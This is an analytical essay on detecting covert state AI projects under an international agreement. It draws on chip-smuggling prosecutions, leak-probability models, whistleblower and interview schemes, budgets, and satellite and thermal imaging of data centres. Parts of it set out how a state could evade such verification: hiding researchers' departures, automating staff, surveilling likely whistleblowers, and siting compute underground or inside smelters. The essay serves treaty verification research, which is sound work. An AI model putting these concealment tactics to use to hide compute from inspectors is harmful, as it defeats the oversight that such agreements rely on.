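Super Micro's compliance staff had suspicions well before the public did. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts from the indictment that the staff held up shipments and began audits as the orders grew, but the defendants allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a friendly auditor. Prosecutors say the buyer did not have enough data-centre space for the servers it was ordering, which anyone with access to both figures could have noticed. When company auditors came in August 2025 and Commerce Department officials came in December, the group allegedly showed them non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for the December visit.

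The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges became public 29 months later. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The third defendant is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the defendants deceived it.

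Huawei obtained its stock of TSMC dies through intermediaries that ordered new ones for it, although US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

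By then Huawei had the dies. If they yield about 750,000 working Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly four-fifths of the computing power of an H100, they amount to about 600,000 H100e. That is nearly as much as Epoch's median for all smuggling, and Epoch's list of cases does not include this case. TSMC's records would have shown no dies missing, because TSMC knew how many it had made and to whom it had delivered them, and was wrong only about who would use them. The discovery also depended on Huawei putting the dies into products that an outsider could obtain, whereas a covert project would keep its chips.

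The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how long a suspicion of diversion can remain unresolved. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's inspectors catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The gap of about 50,000 chips proves little by itself. Nvidia says it has accounted for all the chips, and Bloomberg's reporters found discrepancies but no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath Online. Some chips may have been waiting for installation. US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

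The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. Singapore's police opened their own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says the Singaporean authorities learned of the US interest only on 24 June 2025, when US officials came to check on the company. The police needed records from the countries at both ends of the route and repeatedly asked Washington for help getting them from Super Micro, but received little. Super Micro says it has been responsive.

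In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, traced Megaspeed's ownership through several layers of companies to people who "may have ties" to China. It also searched trade data for restricted chips and found 50 shipments that had gone to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, about 0.5% of the sum in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS considers its totals far too low because it could count only chips named in the paperwork.

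On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to them without a licence. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. The US government has Nvidia's records and access to the sites, but two years after the first suspicions it has still not said publicly whether 50,000 chips are missing.

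### Why the visible share is not a detection rate

If smugglers moved 660,000 H100e, Epoch's median estimate, and public allegations cover 282,000, then about 43 per cent of the smuggling has become visible. The share would be 97 per cent at the low end of Epoch's interval and 18 per cent at the high end. If the Megaspeed allegations proved false, the remaining allegations would cover 171,000 H100e, or 26 per cent of the current median, though the median would then fall as well.

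The first problem with converting 43 per cent over two years into an annual detection rate of about 24 per cent (1 − √0.57) is that the calculation is circular. Epoch estimated the total partly by assuming what share of smuggling comes to light, so dividing the known cases by that total mostly gives back a version of the assumption. The result is higher than the assumed 25 per cent because every allegation is counted as true, and because the resale estimate also affects the total.

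The share also counts chips rather than projects, so it is not a detection rate for projects. Two big cases make up most of the visible total, and dozens of small smugglers may have escaped notice without changing the share much. A covert project might be a single large operation that investigators either find or miss.

The timing of detection matters more for an agreement. Epoch notes that detection is easier than interception, since an investigator who catches a repeat offender can trace years of earlier sales. The chips from those sales then count as detected, even though they are already in use in China. The Super Micro servers that allegedly left in spring 2025 became public knowledge about ten months later. Chips smuggled in late 2025 had only a few months to surface before Epoch published, so the share of them detected may still rise.

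Governments can also know much more than the public. Alan Hsu, a businessman near Houston, began buying restricted chips in October 2024 through a company that had been dormant for years. Investigators knew about him by February 2025, four months later, when Commerce agents stopped one of his shipments, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips had reached China, and the authorities prevented a further $100 million from leaving. Police arrested Hsu in May 2025, but the case became public only in December, 14 months after he began buying the chips, as KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported.

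### Trackers in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to end up in China. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro. Some trackers were in the packaging and others inside the servers, and investigators used them to build cases against smugglers. Some of the sources said resellers in China had learned to look for the trackers.

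Unlike sales records, a tracker can reveal a diversion while it is happening and show where the chips went. But to plant one, investigators must first have a reason to suspect a shipment and be able to reach it before it leaves. Under an agreement, exporters could openly attach trackers to every shipment, and inspections would follow if a tracker stopped transmitting.

### From smugglers to a state

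The smuggling record probably understates what a determined search could find. When CNAS examined the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget, the bureau had about $55 million a year for enforcement, while smugglers in three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit. CNAS recommended that US intelligence agencies make chip smuggling a top priority, which suggests that it wasn't one already. Singapore, a main transit point, does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and acts only when someone breaks its own laws. Under an agreement, inspectors would have a register, access to sites and the right to see every party's records, and a country that suspected a secret AI programme would spend far more than $55 million to find it.

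Enforcement is already getting stricter. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for US-based companies, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

On the other hand, smugglers were unusually exposed because they had to find customers, so reporters could call them and ask for prices. Epoch's whole resale estimate depends on this openness. A state that supplied only its own project would leave no such market to observe, and Epoch notes that journalists have much more trouble learning about imports that the final user arranges internally.

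The smugglers also operated in places where governments other than China's could act against them. Investigators questioned suppliers in California, stopped a shipment in Atlanta and inspected warehouses in Southeast Asia. The public record usually ends once the chips enter China. Prosecutors in the Hsu case did not say how anyone was using the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names the Chinese company Alibaba as a recipient of the diverted servers, which Alibaba denies. American officials may know more, but the information they have published is not enough for an inspector to find the building where the chips are kept.

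A state that diverted chips from its own factories would never use the part of the route where smugglers were caught. The smuggling record is therefore a fair guide only to a project that buys chips abroad, and such a project would have to be very large by smuggling standards. The AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million H100e is more than ten times the amount in the Super Micro case, although newer chips would fit the same computing power into fewer boxes.

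Smugglers have nevertheless collectively come close to that scale. Subtracting the publicly alleged chips from Epoch's median estimate leaves about 380,000 H100e in China with no public trace, or 1.7 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. That is slightly more than the 1.4 per cent at the top of the AI Futures interval. The two figures measure different things, however. The smuggled chips belong to many owners, most of them probably commercial, and a Chinese government that honoured an agreement could find and declare many of the chips.

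Delays like those in the smuggling cases would matter most around the time a deal is signed. Evidence fit to present took 29 months in the Super Micro case, so a state that began buying chips a year before a deal could well sign it before anyone had such evidence. The same delay would be less harmful later. If the other parties had four years to detect a project, proof after 29 months would leave them 19 months to spare, provided they could also find out where the chips had gone.

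## Researchers, engineers and money as sources of exposure

A covert AI project needs people to install its chips, supply them with power and write software for them, and any of those people could expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists the employees who would know about an undeclared stock of AI chips. Besides AI researchers and engineers, they include the officials who order and coordinate the project, the specialists who design the cluster, the workers who build, maintain and guard the site, and the staff who handle purchasing, contracts and accounts. Some employees of the firms that supply the chips, energy and other equipment would also know something.

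### How many people a project needs

The research team is the easiest part to estimate because developers sometimes publish the names of those who worked on a model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Of these, the companies listed 85, 222 and 712 as core contributors. The counts are only a rough guide to what a project would need now, because the companies used different criteria and the models date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who designed and managed the infrastructure.

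Builders, guards and suppliers do not appear on such lists. If a project had three of them for every researcher, which is a guess, a research team the size of Gemini's would bring the total to about 5,000 people. Far fewer might know what the project was for. But an electrician who wired a server hall without knowing its purpose could still tell an inspector that the hall exists, which would contradict a declaration that left it out.

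A project may also need a few people with rare skills. A state that wanted to defeat any security features the parties had installed in their chips would need specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report being approached. Secretly altering a chip's design at the factory would involve more people, since such changes normally go through several layers of approval and leave records.

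Splitting a project among many small sites makes each building less conspicuous but requires more staff. A stock of 500,000 H100e split among 50 sites would need technicians and guards at each. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowers to remain useful for detecting training even when a state spreads it over many clusters.

### What the silence of known researchers can reveal

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign physics journals in a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and the Americans who had led research on nuclear fission were no longer publishing on it. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin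 to urge a Soviet programme.

Flyorov was right about the bomb. American physicists had voluntarily begun to withhold fission papers in 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed, but he could not tell from their silence how large the effort was or where it was taking place. Soviet spies in Britain had already sent Moscow more specific reports, so his letter was not the only reason Stalin approved a programme in 1942.

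The inference worked because fission had been an active, openly published field with a few well-known leaders. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so silence from one of them is weak evidence of a covert project. It would be stronger evidence if a university group or a company that used to publish freely suddenly stopped. Analysts could also follow individuals, starting with published lists of contributors. They would look for specialists who leave a job without announcing another, stop attending conferences and stop answering former co-authors.

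Suppose analysts follow 10,000 researchers, of whom 5 per cent normally disappear from view each year because they change careers or join a secretive company. That is 500 people, give or take about 22 by chance. If a covert project took another 300, the total would rise to 800, far more than chance could explain. But the same rise would occur if companies became more secretive and the normal rate went up to 8 per cent. To distinguish the two cases, the analysts would have to look at who had gone. Three hundred people who between them had all the skills for one large training run would be more suspicious than 300 with nothing in common.

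A careful state would try to leave no gap in researchers' public records, for example by keeping them in their official posts and letting them go on publishing minor results. The forum essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which is about companies that want to hide rapid progress, suggests moving staff whom AI has replaced to other teams so that outsiders do not see a sudden exodus. If people did leave, the company could say it wanted a smaller, more talented workforce.

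### A model of how secrets leak

Even if nobody notices who is missing, someone on the project may talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, devised a formula for the probability of this, originally to test popular beliefs such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* per year of revealing it, by accident or on purpose, the probability that it has come out after *t* years is

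*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

The term (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that all *N* people keep quiet for a year, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one reveals the secret. Grimes treats that chance as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The exponential then gives the chance that the secret is kept for *t* years at that rate.

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets of American government bodies that people working for them had exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent. Setting *L* to one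 half and solving for *p* gives a lower bound:

*p* = 1 − (1 − ln 2/*t*)^(1/*N*)

For PRISM, Grimes took *N* as 30,000, the whole staff of the NSA, and *t* as six years, which gives 4.09 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee case, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gives 4.20 in a million. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure. He used the lowest of the three to be generous to the conspirators.

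For a covert project with constant staff, the formula gives these chances of a leak within five years:

| People who know | At 4.09 in a million | At 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 99% |

At the low rate, a state could let about 1,250 people into the secret and keep the chance of a leak over ten years below 5 per cent. That is roughly as many people as Google listed for Gemini.

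A real project would probably grow over time, which the original formula does not allow for. Grimes (2016) acknowledged this in *Correction* and replaced the constant rate with one added up year by year. If staff rose steadily from zero to 5,000 over five years, the corrected formula gives a leak probability of about 5 per cent at the low rate, half the figure for a constant staff of 5,000.

### How far to trust the leak rate

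Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes drew his rate only from secrets that came out. Including similar secrets that have survived would lower the rate. Grimes concedes that this bias is possible but thinks his other choices outweigh it, mainly his choice to count an institution's entire staff as if they all knew. If only 3,000 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the rate would be ten times as high, and a project of 5,000 people would have a 60 per cent chance of leaking within five years instead of 10 per cent. The first bias can't be measured, because nobody knows how many similar secrets have survived.

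Hagen also points out that a single leak is often not enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to large amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward before Snowden. None of them had much effect, and Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Buxtun, too, tried several times before anyone acted.

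The three cases also have little in common with each other or with a covert AI project. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals while it was still running, for example. But all three whistleblowers worked for the institution concerned and had no part in the scheme they exposed. Colleagues who were never told about a covert project inside a large laboratory or ministry may likewise find out about it.

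Another limit is that the yearly rate in the formula cannot exceed 1, so even a secret known to millions would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first year. This hardly affects the results for a few thousand people at the low rate. The assumption that leaks are independent and unaffected by past events matters more. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* states this assumption explicitly in a later version of the model. In practice, one arrest or dismissal could change how everyone else behaves.

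The figure of 4 in a million is therefore best taken as an illustration. The number of people who know still matters as much as their loyalty, because halving the staff has almost the same effect on the chance of exposure as halving the rate per person.

### When a foreign service is looking

Grimes's model covers only exposure by the conspirators themselves, but foreign intelligence agencies would also be searching for a covert AI project. They could offer staff money or a new life abroad, break into staff computers and intercept calls. This would make any one employee more likely to give something away, and it could expose the project even if no employee leaked anything.

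The second effect can be included by adding the yearly rate of discovery from outside, *e*, to the yearly rate of leaks from inside, *φ*. The chance of exposure over *t* years is then 1 − exp(−*t*[*φ* + *e*]). For a staff of 5,000 at the low leak rate, *φ* is about 0.02. If a foreign intelligence service raised *e* from zero to 0.1, the chance of exposure over five years would rise from 10 to 45 per cent. Nobody has measured *e* for a project of this kind, but it would not have to be large to matter more than spontaneous leaks.

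A foreign intelligence service also needs less from a source than the public does. An agency can use a remark that no newspaper would print to decide which building to photograph or whose telephone to tap. If the source stays secret, the public may never learn that the project has been compromised, so a list of public scandals understates how often governments learn about covert projects.

The hiding state would respond by vetting its staff more strictly, watching them and telling each of them less, which would lower the rate again. Baker and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of any method that relies on personnel, because a small, loyal and closely watched group may reveal very little. On balance, an active foreign intelligence service should still raise the chance of detection. The precautions would also slow the research by keeping researchers from discussing their work with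 each other.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

An agreement could make it easier for people to come forward. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes secure and anonymous channels, legal support, rewards for information that proves correct, and protection across borders. The model for the rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement over its misuse of customers' money, and three people who had reported the misuse later received $83 million in total.

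A state that breaks an AI agreement would probably not pay a fine, so whistleblowers could not be given a share of it and the other parties would have to fund the rewards themselves. Large rewards also attract false accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone has independently confirmed the claim.

Giving researchers a safe way to contact inspectors is harder. A government can film its researchers, tamper with their computers and cut off their internet access, and ordinary encryption does not help someone whose screen is being watched. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last equally long, so that a guard outside could not tell who had talked. Inside, employees could privately check their employer's declarations about work they know. To protect trade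 secrets, the parties would agree beforehand which questions inspectors may ask.

Inspectors could also interview staff during the same visits. Even unwilling interviewees may reveal something, because inspectors can compare their answers for contradictions and test whether someone presented as a training engineer knows what a training engineer should know. But staff can rehearse a common story, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of interviews unclear. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Visits and interviews need no new technology and could start soon after an agreement.

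Neither method reaches the staff of a covert project directly, because a state will not give inspectors access to people whose work it denies. It can offer only employees of declared laboratories, but they may know which colleagues have left and may have heard where they went.

Fewer people are likely to use such a scheme in an authoritarian state, where an employee who reports a violation cannot count on independent courts or newspapers for protection. The other party can offer asylum, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but relatives who stay behind could still be punished, and the state may not let the employee leave. The forum essay describes a hypothetical North Korean project whose researchers live on the site for years, take regular lie-detector tests and receive false news about the rest of the work. Its author admits knowing little about how North Korea runs such projects, but believes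 that many autocracies would adopt these measures if they were cheap enough.

Democracies punish leaks as well. The United States prosecuted Drake, and an American who told Chinese inspectors about a secret American project would risk an espionage charge unless the agreement and domestic law protected such reports. But an American project would also face a freer press and a legislature with some access to secrets, so it would probably stay secret for less time than a Chinese project with the same staff.

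Whistleblowers also have to convince people. A claim that a laboratory has built something extraordinary would sound like the usual exaggeration about AI. One reader of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* thought that a whistleblower would need model outputs, logs or extensive internal correspondence. Another pointed out that an organisation could spread false leaks in advance so that nobody would believe a real one. Under an agreement, a whistleblower could give inspectors something easier to check, such as the address of a building.

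### What the money would show

Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so 500,000 would cost about $16 billion. Newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth about $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that the chips in that case were equivalent to 141,000 H100s (141,000 H100e). If both figures cover the same servers, the price was about $18,000 per H100e, and 500,000 H100e would cost about $9 billion. The AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million H100e would cost three times as much, $27 billion to $47 billion. Buildings, electricity and wages would add to these costs.

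Large states have secret budgets on this scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracing the Rise and Fall of Intelligence Spending* reports that the US government first declassified its total intelligence budget, $26.6 billion, in the 1990s, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so a hardware bill of $9 billion to $16 billion, paid over two years, would be 8 to 15 per cent of that budget each year in today's money. The same account reports that American intelligence spending more than doubled in real terms between 1980 and 1989, when the total was still secret. A secret budget could therefore grow by enough to pay for a covert project without the public seeing the increase.

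The contents of such a secret budget can still leak. In May 2026 current and former US officials told the New York Times about a secret request for $9 billion to give American spy agencies the chips they needed to run the latest AI models. The White House had approved the request but Congress had not yet done so, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the report, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). At $18,000 per H100e, the full $9 billion would buy 500,000 H100e, but part of the money was for data centres with the power and liquid cooling that Nvidia's newest chips require.

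The request became public before most of the money was available, let alone the chips. It had to pass through many offices, and some of the people in them talked. The White House refused to discuss the shortage of chips and complained about leaks. But this was an ordinary procurement plan that no treaty prohibited, and officials who discussed it with a reporter might be more careful about a project whose exposure could end an agreement. The news report also did not say where the chips would go.

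The administration was moving a further $800 million from other purposes without waiting for Congress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That alone would pay for about 45,000 H100e at the lower price. A government with a weaker legislature could move far more this way and tell fewer people. An approved purchase for an intelligence agency would also be good cover for a diversion, because the agency could cite security and refuse to show inspectors its chips.

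Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks should flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware and that governments should compare those reports with customs data. Banks already report suspicious payments to the US Treasury, and in the early 2010s one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery ring, several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. A state could hide behind shell companies, as the chip smugglers did. Payments abroad are easier to trace than purchases a state makes from its own factories through its own banks, because no foreign authority receives reports of those.

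Diverting chips that a company already owns may require no purchase. But the company would lose an asset worth billions of dollars, and its accounts would show a loss, a payment from the state or revenue from a fictitious customer. Baker and colleagues list financial audits among the supplementary checks and note that false accounts are harder to maintain when accountants can report them.

### If AI systems replace most of the staff

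AI systems can already do some AI research, and a covert project could use them in place of people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers and keep the secret much better than a large human team. An AI worker cannot go home and tell a relative about the project, and the project's leaders can log everything it does, question it without limit and erase its memory. The leaders could also use AI to monitor the remaining employees' computers and identify likely whistleblowers, and then keep those people away from sensitive work.

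How much this lowers the chance of a leak depends on who knew the secret before. Suppose AI replaces nine in ten of the 1,250 researchers in the 5,000-person project. If all the staff know about the project, the number who know falls from 5,000 to 3,875, and the chance of a leak over five years at the low rate falls from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. If only the researchers know, the number falls from 1,250 to 125, and the chance falls from 2.5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The claim is therefore strong only for a project that can hide its purpose from its builders, guards and suppliers.

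Baker and colleagues agree that automation could weaken methods that rely on personnel, but they expect people to continue to lead projects, oversee the AI systems, and do construction and maintenance. They also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and they could report the removal.

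AI workers, unlike human researchers, run on the same kind of chips that the project has to hide. Hidden chips that run AI researchers can't be used to train the next model, so the project must either train with fewer chips or divert more hardware and accept the greater risk. The essay also concedes that chips and electricity would remain hard to conceal however few people worked on the project.

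## Whether the data centre itself can be hidden

Even a covert project with few employees has to put its chips in a building, supply them with electricity and get rid of the heat. How conspicuous the building is depends mainly on how much power the chips draw.

### Power and heat

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) once the rest of its server, the network and cooling are included, twice what the chip itself draws, so 500,000 of them need about 700 megawatts (MW). Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which would make chips four times as efficient in three years. Matching the computing power of 500,000 H100s with those chips would take only about 175 MW.

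Known sites fit these figures fairly well. Colossus, a data centre run by the AI company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100e would fall from 1.2 to 0.44 kW, not counting cooling. A covert project, however, would be limited to whatever chips it had managed to divert.

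| Site or plant | Power |
|---|---|
| Covert project with 500,000 H100s | 700 MW |
| The same computing power on chips four times as efficient | 175 MW |
| xAI's Colossus | 300 MW |
| Meta's Prometheus, Ohio | 691 MW |
| xAI's Colossus 2 (forecast for 2026, with 1.4 million H100e) | about 1,000 MW |
| Aluminium smelter making 440,000 tonnes a year | about 700 MW |
| Steelworks melting 3 million tonnes of scrap a year | about 170 MW |

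The Prometheus figure is Epoch AI's, as quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Colossus 2 forecast comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The industrial figures are based on assumed electricity use of 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminium and half a megawatt-hour per tonne of steel.

A 700 MW site would be one of the larger AI data centres in the world, but it would use only as much electricity as an ordinary aluminium smelter. China makes more than 40 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes as much power as about 90 such sites. Running all year, the site would use about 0.06 per cent of China's electricity, far too little to notice in national statistics. It might well be the largest consumer in its district, so local grid data would be more useful. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could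 obtain such data by espionage and use a site's energy consumption to roughly estimate its computing.

Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat. Cooling towers would have to evaporate about 25,000 tonnes of water a day to remove 700 MW of heat. Air-cooled systems use much less water but need large banks of fans outdoors.

### From construction site to working data centre

Satellite images show the most about a data centre while it is being built. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst can follow the land clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, and finally the cooling equipment and substations. Before the roof is on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Among the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked, the time from the start of construction to 1,000 MW ranged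 from 1 to 3.6 years. A state that broke ground one year before a deal would therefore probably still be building when it signed.

The pictures also remain in archives, so an analyst who later suspects a finished building can look up older images and see what went into it. An image from May 2024, for example, shows fenced construction yards in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced that it was building a data centre there.

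Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes a finished AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. A covert site might do without the generators, since a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, but it would still need cooling. A state that generated power on site would avoid a new high-voltage line, but turbines have exhaust stacks and need fuel. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre by April 2025, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

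Deliveries of the chips would attract less attention. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so half a million chips would arrive as roughly 8,000 tonnes of freight, or several hundred truckloads spread over months. Large power transformers are easier to notice because one can weigh over 100 tonnes and must travel on a special vehicle.

### What open researchers have measured

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from its cooling equipment. Analysts count the units, measure their fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat units of that size can remove. At Google's Omaha site, one building had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

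Judging by the specifications, the method could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, but it had tuned the model on the same data, so the range probably understates the method's error. In a further analysis, Epoch calculated that 80 per cent of its power estimates were within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists reports estimates for Colossus ranging from about 200 to 500 MW.

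Misidentifying equipment causes bigger errors. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Even an exact power figure would leave the amount of computing uncertain, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. A 175 MW site could hold 125,000 H100s, or newer chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s. Analysts would have to narrow the range using sales records or information from someone who had been in the building.

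Imagery also helps to check owners' claims about sites they have disclosed. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures at Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Under an agreement, inspectors could compare a state's declarations with images in the same way.

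### Finding a site nobody has reported

Researchers usually knew where to look before they made these measurements. Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news, existing databases and social media, then looks for permits and images. Its researchers first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a New York Times report. They narrowed the location to Madison County, searched images for cleared land, and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centres by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft sites that they noticed while looking for Prometheus.

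On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power (90 per cent interval: 30 to 79 per cent), up from about 15 per cent thirteen months earlier. That is fast progress for a small institute, but it was looking for sites whose owners publicise them or have to file permits. Epoch says that many data centres under 100 MW could together provide a significant amount of computing. Most of the sites still missing from its database are probably ones that nobody has tried to hide.

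The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite imagery is not well suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present".

A government could easily afford the satellite images. At about $15 per square kilometre, the lowest commercial price the federation mentions, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, and the United States has its own satellites. Telling a covert data centre from other buildings would be much harder. If a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and software wrongly flagged one in 200, analysts would have 500 false leads. They would also have to rule out legitimate AI data centres. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* counts more than 250 of these in the network China is building.

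Thermal imagery might help reveal a hidden data centre. Wasil and colleagues consider it particularly promising because the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask. The Federation of American Scientists left testing it to future research, but points to HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 that can resolve details 3.5 metres across. Foundries and chemical plants also use a lot of energy and give off heat, so heat alone does not identify a data centre.

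A large military complex under construction in south-west Beijing shows how ambiguous a suspicious site can be. AsiaNews (2025), summarising a Financial Times report based on satellite images, describes deep excavations that military experts think are for bunkers to protect Chinese leaders in a war. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that the complex could also shelter a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). He points to its area of about 1,500 acres, its tight security and a nearby lake that could provide cooling. He concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government with a covert programme would try to hide such evidence. That argument could be made about any big, guarded site in China or the United States. Signs of far more power or cooling than a command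 centre needs would be better evidence.

### Underground

Putting the data centre underground, as some states have done with nuclear plants, hides the halls but requires a large excavation. A cavern with 50,000 square metres of floor and a 10-metre ceiling would mean removing half a million cubic metres of rock, or more than 30,000 loads for a truck that carries 15 cubic metres. This would probably add years to the project, and the spoil heaps would be visible. The site would still need power lines, access roads and a way to bring the heat to the surface.

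Wasil and colleagues mention pumping the heat into a large body of water. If the cooling water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius, removing 175 MW would take a flow of about 4 cubic metres per second, and removing 700 MW would take about 17, as much as a small river carries. The data centre would have to be close to a large body of water, which would narrow the search, and the warm discharge might show up in thermal images.

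### Inside existing industry

A smelter or power station already has a substation, heavy traffic and waste heat, so a data centre on the same grounds might need few visible additions. But diverting power to the data centre would reduce the plant's output. A smelter that diverted 700 MW would make about 440,000 fewer tonnes of aluminium a year, worth more than $1 billion. It would also take in less raw material while using as much electricity as before. If it kept up production, its electricity use would rise sharply. Its ordinary workers would also notice a part of the plant they could not enter.

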